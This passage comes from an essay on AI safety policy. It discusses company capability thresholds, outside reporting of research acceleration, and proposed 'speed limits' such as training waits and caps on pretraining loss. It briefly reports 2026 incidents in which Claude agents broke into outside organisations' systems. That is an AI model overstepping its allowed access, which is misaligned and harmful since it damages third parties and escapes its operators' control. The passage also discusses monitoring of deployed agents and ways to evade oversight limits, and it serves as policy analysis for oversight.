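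| Software and written proposals for automated safety research | High | Low at first | Low: little time to use them |
| Methods for checking AI-written research | High | Low at first | High |
| Watching deployed agents, reporting incidents and shutting agents down | Moderate: mostly inside AI companies | High: harm spreads through many users | High |
| Routine safety engineering by people | Low: AI will soon do it cheaply | High | High: no later chance to do it |
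| Agreements to slow development | High: they lengthen the window | Moderate: progress is already slower | Very high: they may create the only window |

For the research-first order, Wehner recommends leaving engineering-heavy work for AI to do later and concentrating on new ideas and on identifying how things could go wrong. This advice depends on automated research arriving first. Otherwise, a researcher who postpones routine experiments until AI can run them cheaply may find that the same AI is already dangerous. Writing proposals and tests is safer because people can use them even if the AI help never comes.

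Automated AI research is currently ahead, at least on the engineering side, which favours preparing for automated safety work now. But the 2026 incidents show that some of the work needed if long-horizon agency arrives first should also start now.

### Company thresholds

AI companies' safety policies call for stronger precautions when a model reaches a stated level of capability. Several of these levels concern automated research, so the policies suit some orders of arrival better than others.

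On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared that its threshold for AI-accelerated progress had been met. The threshold covers acceleration the company expects as well as acceleration it has observed, and in this case the company only expected it. Acting on a forecast makes sense when the time to act is shrinking, because a company that waits for proof may use up much of that time collecting it. But outsiders can't check a forecast that rests on private data.

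If agency arrives first, a threshold of this kind would trigger too late, because agents would do serious harm while progress stayed near its old pace. Something like this has already happened. Claude broke into outside organisations' systems months before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "high" level when it helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. It reaches the "critical" level if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, a model generation's worth of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks, for example). At that pace, three more generations of models would arrive during three months of confirmation, so the speed test could confirm the danger only after much of the time to respond had passed.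 The framework lists long-range autonomy and self-replication as risks for further research and sets no equivalent thresholds for them, so it is weakest if harmful agency comes first.

Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has one level for partial automation, when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than before, and another for full automation, when AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost. The framework also considers models that could reason well enough to undermine human control, which makes it somewhat better suited to the agency-first order. But the 2026 incidents showed that a model can be reckless with other people's computers without planning to escape control.

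If the milestones arrive together, even a well-chosen research threshold gives little warning, because the model that crosses it is already dangerous. A company would have to act at a much lower level of capability, such as when its agents can complete month-long projects under supervision.

The tests behind these thresholds are also becoming too easy for models. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because models had reached the top scores on its best tests. Kinniment and colleagues found the same problem in METR's evaluations. When tests can no longer rule out a capability, a company has to rely on its staff's judgement of their own models, and it has a commercial interest in what they conclude.

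### Reporting acceleration

Toner and colleagues warn that research could speed up enormously in secret inside AI companies, with few visible effects until the resulting systems start operating in the outside world. They propose collecting indicators of automation more systematically. Existing laws that require some openness from AI developers don't focus on this.

Better data might still not settle the argument. Toner and colleagues observe that people who expect an explosion and people who expect a plateau make different assumptions about how AI research works, so both can interpret the same new data as consistent with their view. Data on outcomes, such as how much sooner a model reached a given capability, would be harder to explain away than data on activity, but would come later.

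Companies also object that such figures help competitors, which is why Anthropic redacted much of what METR saw. Giving outside evaluators access to internal data partly solves this problem. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk from agents they used internally. METR said it had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. Amodei has since committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, and wants governments to require the same of its competitors.

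This sort of reporting should help in all three orders if the evaluators look at agents' behaviour as well as research speed. An evaluator inside OpenAI who saw the message board in May might have recognised its importance. But evaluators can only report a problem, and the company or a government still has to act on it.

### Limiting acceleration

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws including a speed limit on AI improving itself. As a first step, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each of its most advanced new models before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (Reuters, 2026) describes this as a response to safety concerns. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) notes that the proposed law would require a much longer wait of 60 to 90 days.

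The wait applies to capabilities research, so Anthropic could use the new model for safety work during those two weeks. Wehner had suggested this kind of head start, but for a month. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly short, and supposes that AI might need only six more generations once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would add 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which could more than double a ten-month window. These figures are upper limits, because the company can continue its research with the previous model during each wait.

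Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that Anthropic is also delaying its next model by six weeks and transferring more than 100 staff to safety work. The transfer may matter more than the delay if it makes safety research permanently faster.

OpenAI's chief scientist has suggested a different kind of limit. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that developers use a model's ability to predict text as a shared measure of progress. After pretraining, a model's average error in predicting the next token of a text is its pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

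loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Here each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and N is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Pachocki expects powerful new capabilities when the loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. Developers would agree not to pass a limit until they reached a milestone in monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's methods of reading a model's written reasoning.

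There may be little time to agree on one. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated that this loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. At the recent rate, OpenAI's models would cross the range that Pachocki describes in about seven weeks, compared with about 11 months at the earlier rate.

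The measure also needs standardising. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 100, the loss per token is 0.77 for the model that divides the passage into 130 tokens and 0.56 for the one that divides it into 180. Dividing the total error by the number of characters instead would largely remove this difference.

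Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* how a company could cheat on such a limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would spot this trick easily but might miss subtler ones.

A limit on pretraining doesn't cover the rest of training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this objection to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but notes that pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general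 capability, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Companies under a pretraining limit would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

A limit on pretraining could change the order of the milestones as well as their dates. Companies use reinforcement learning to train agents to use tools and finish long tasks, while Redwood Research suspects that research judgement comes mostly from pretraining. If that is right, a pretraining limit would hold back the judgement needed for full automation while much of agency could keep improving, so dangerous autonomy could come first. Larsen and colleagues are less sure that the limit would hold back research, because they think existing pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

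Developers could also spend the pause discovering better training methods and then use them all at once when the limit lifted. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, because the delay is worth having unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. They would prefer to limit research on new pretraining methods as well.

Some critics doubt that there is much to slow down. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accuses the big companies of jumping on a "hype train". The article also reports the suspicion that Anthropic's warnings are a business strategy. METR's measurements make it hard to dismiss the acceleration altogether, but the suspicion about motives is a good reason to have someone other than the leading companies set the limits.

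How much slowing is enough depends on how much safety work remains. If capabilities research returned to its old pace while AI kept safety research at twice its old pace, the 20-month window would allow 40 months' worth of safety work at the old pace. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the job will take many years even with AI's help. On the same assumptions, ten years' worth of work at the old pace would need a five-year window. Lifland points out that the United States' lead over China is much shorter than that, and concludes that a sufficient slowdown would probably need an international agreement.
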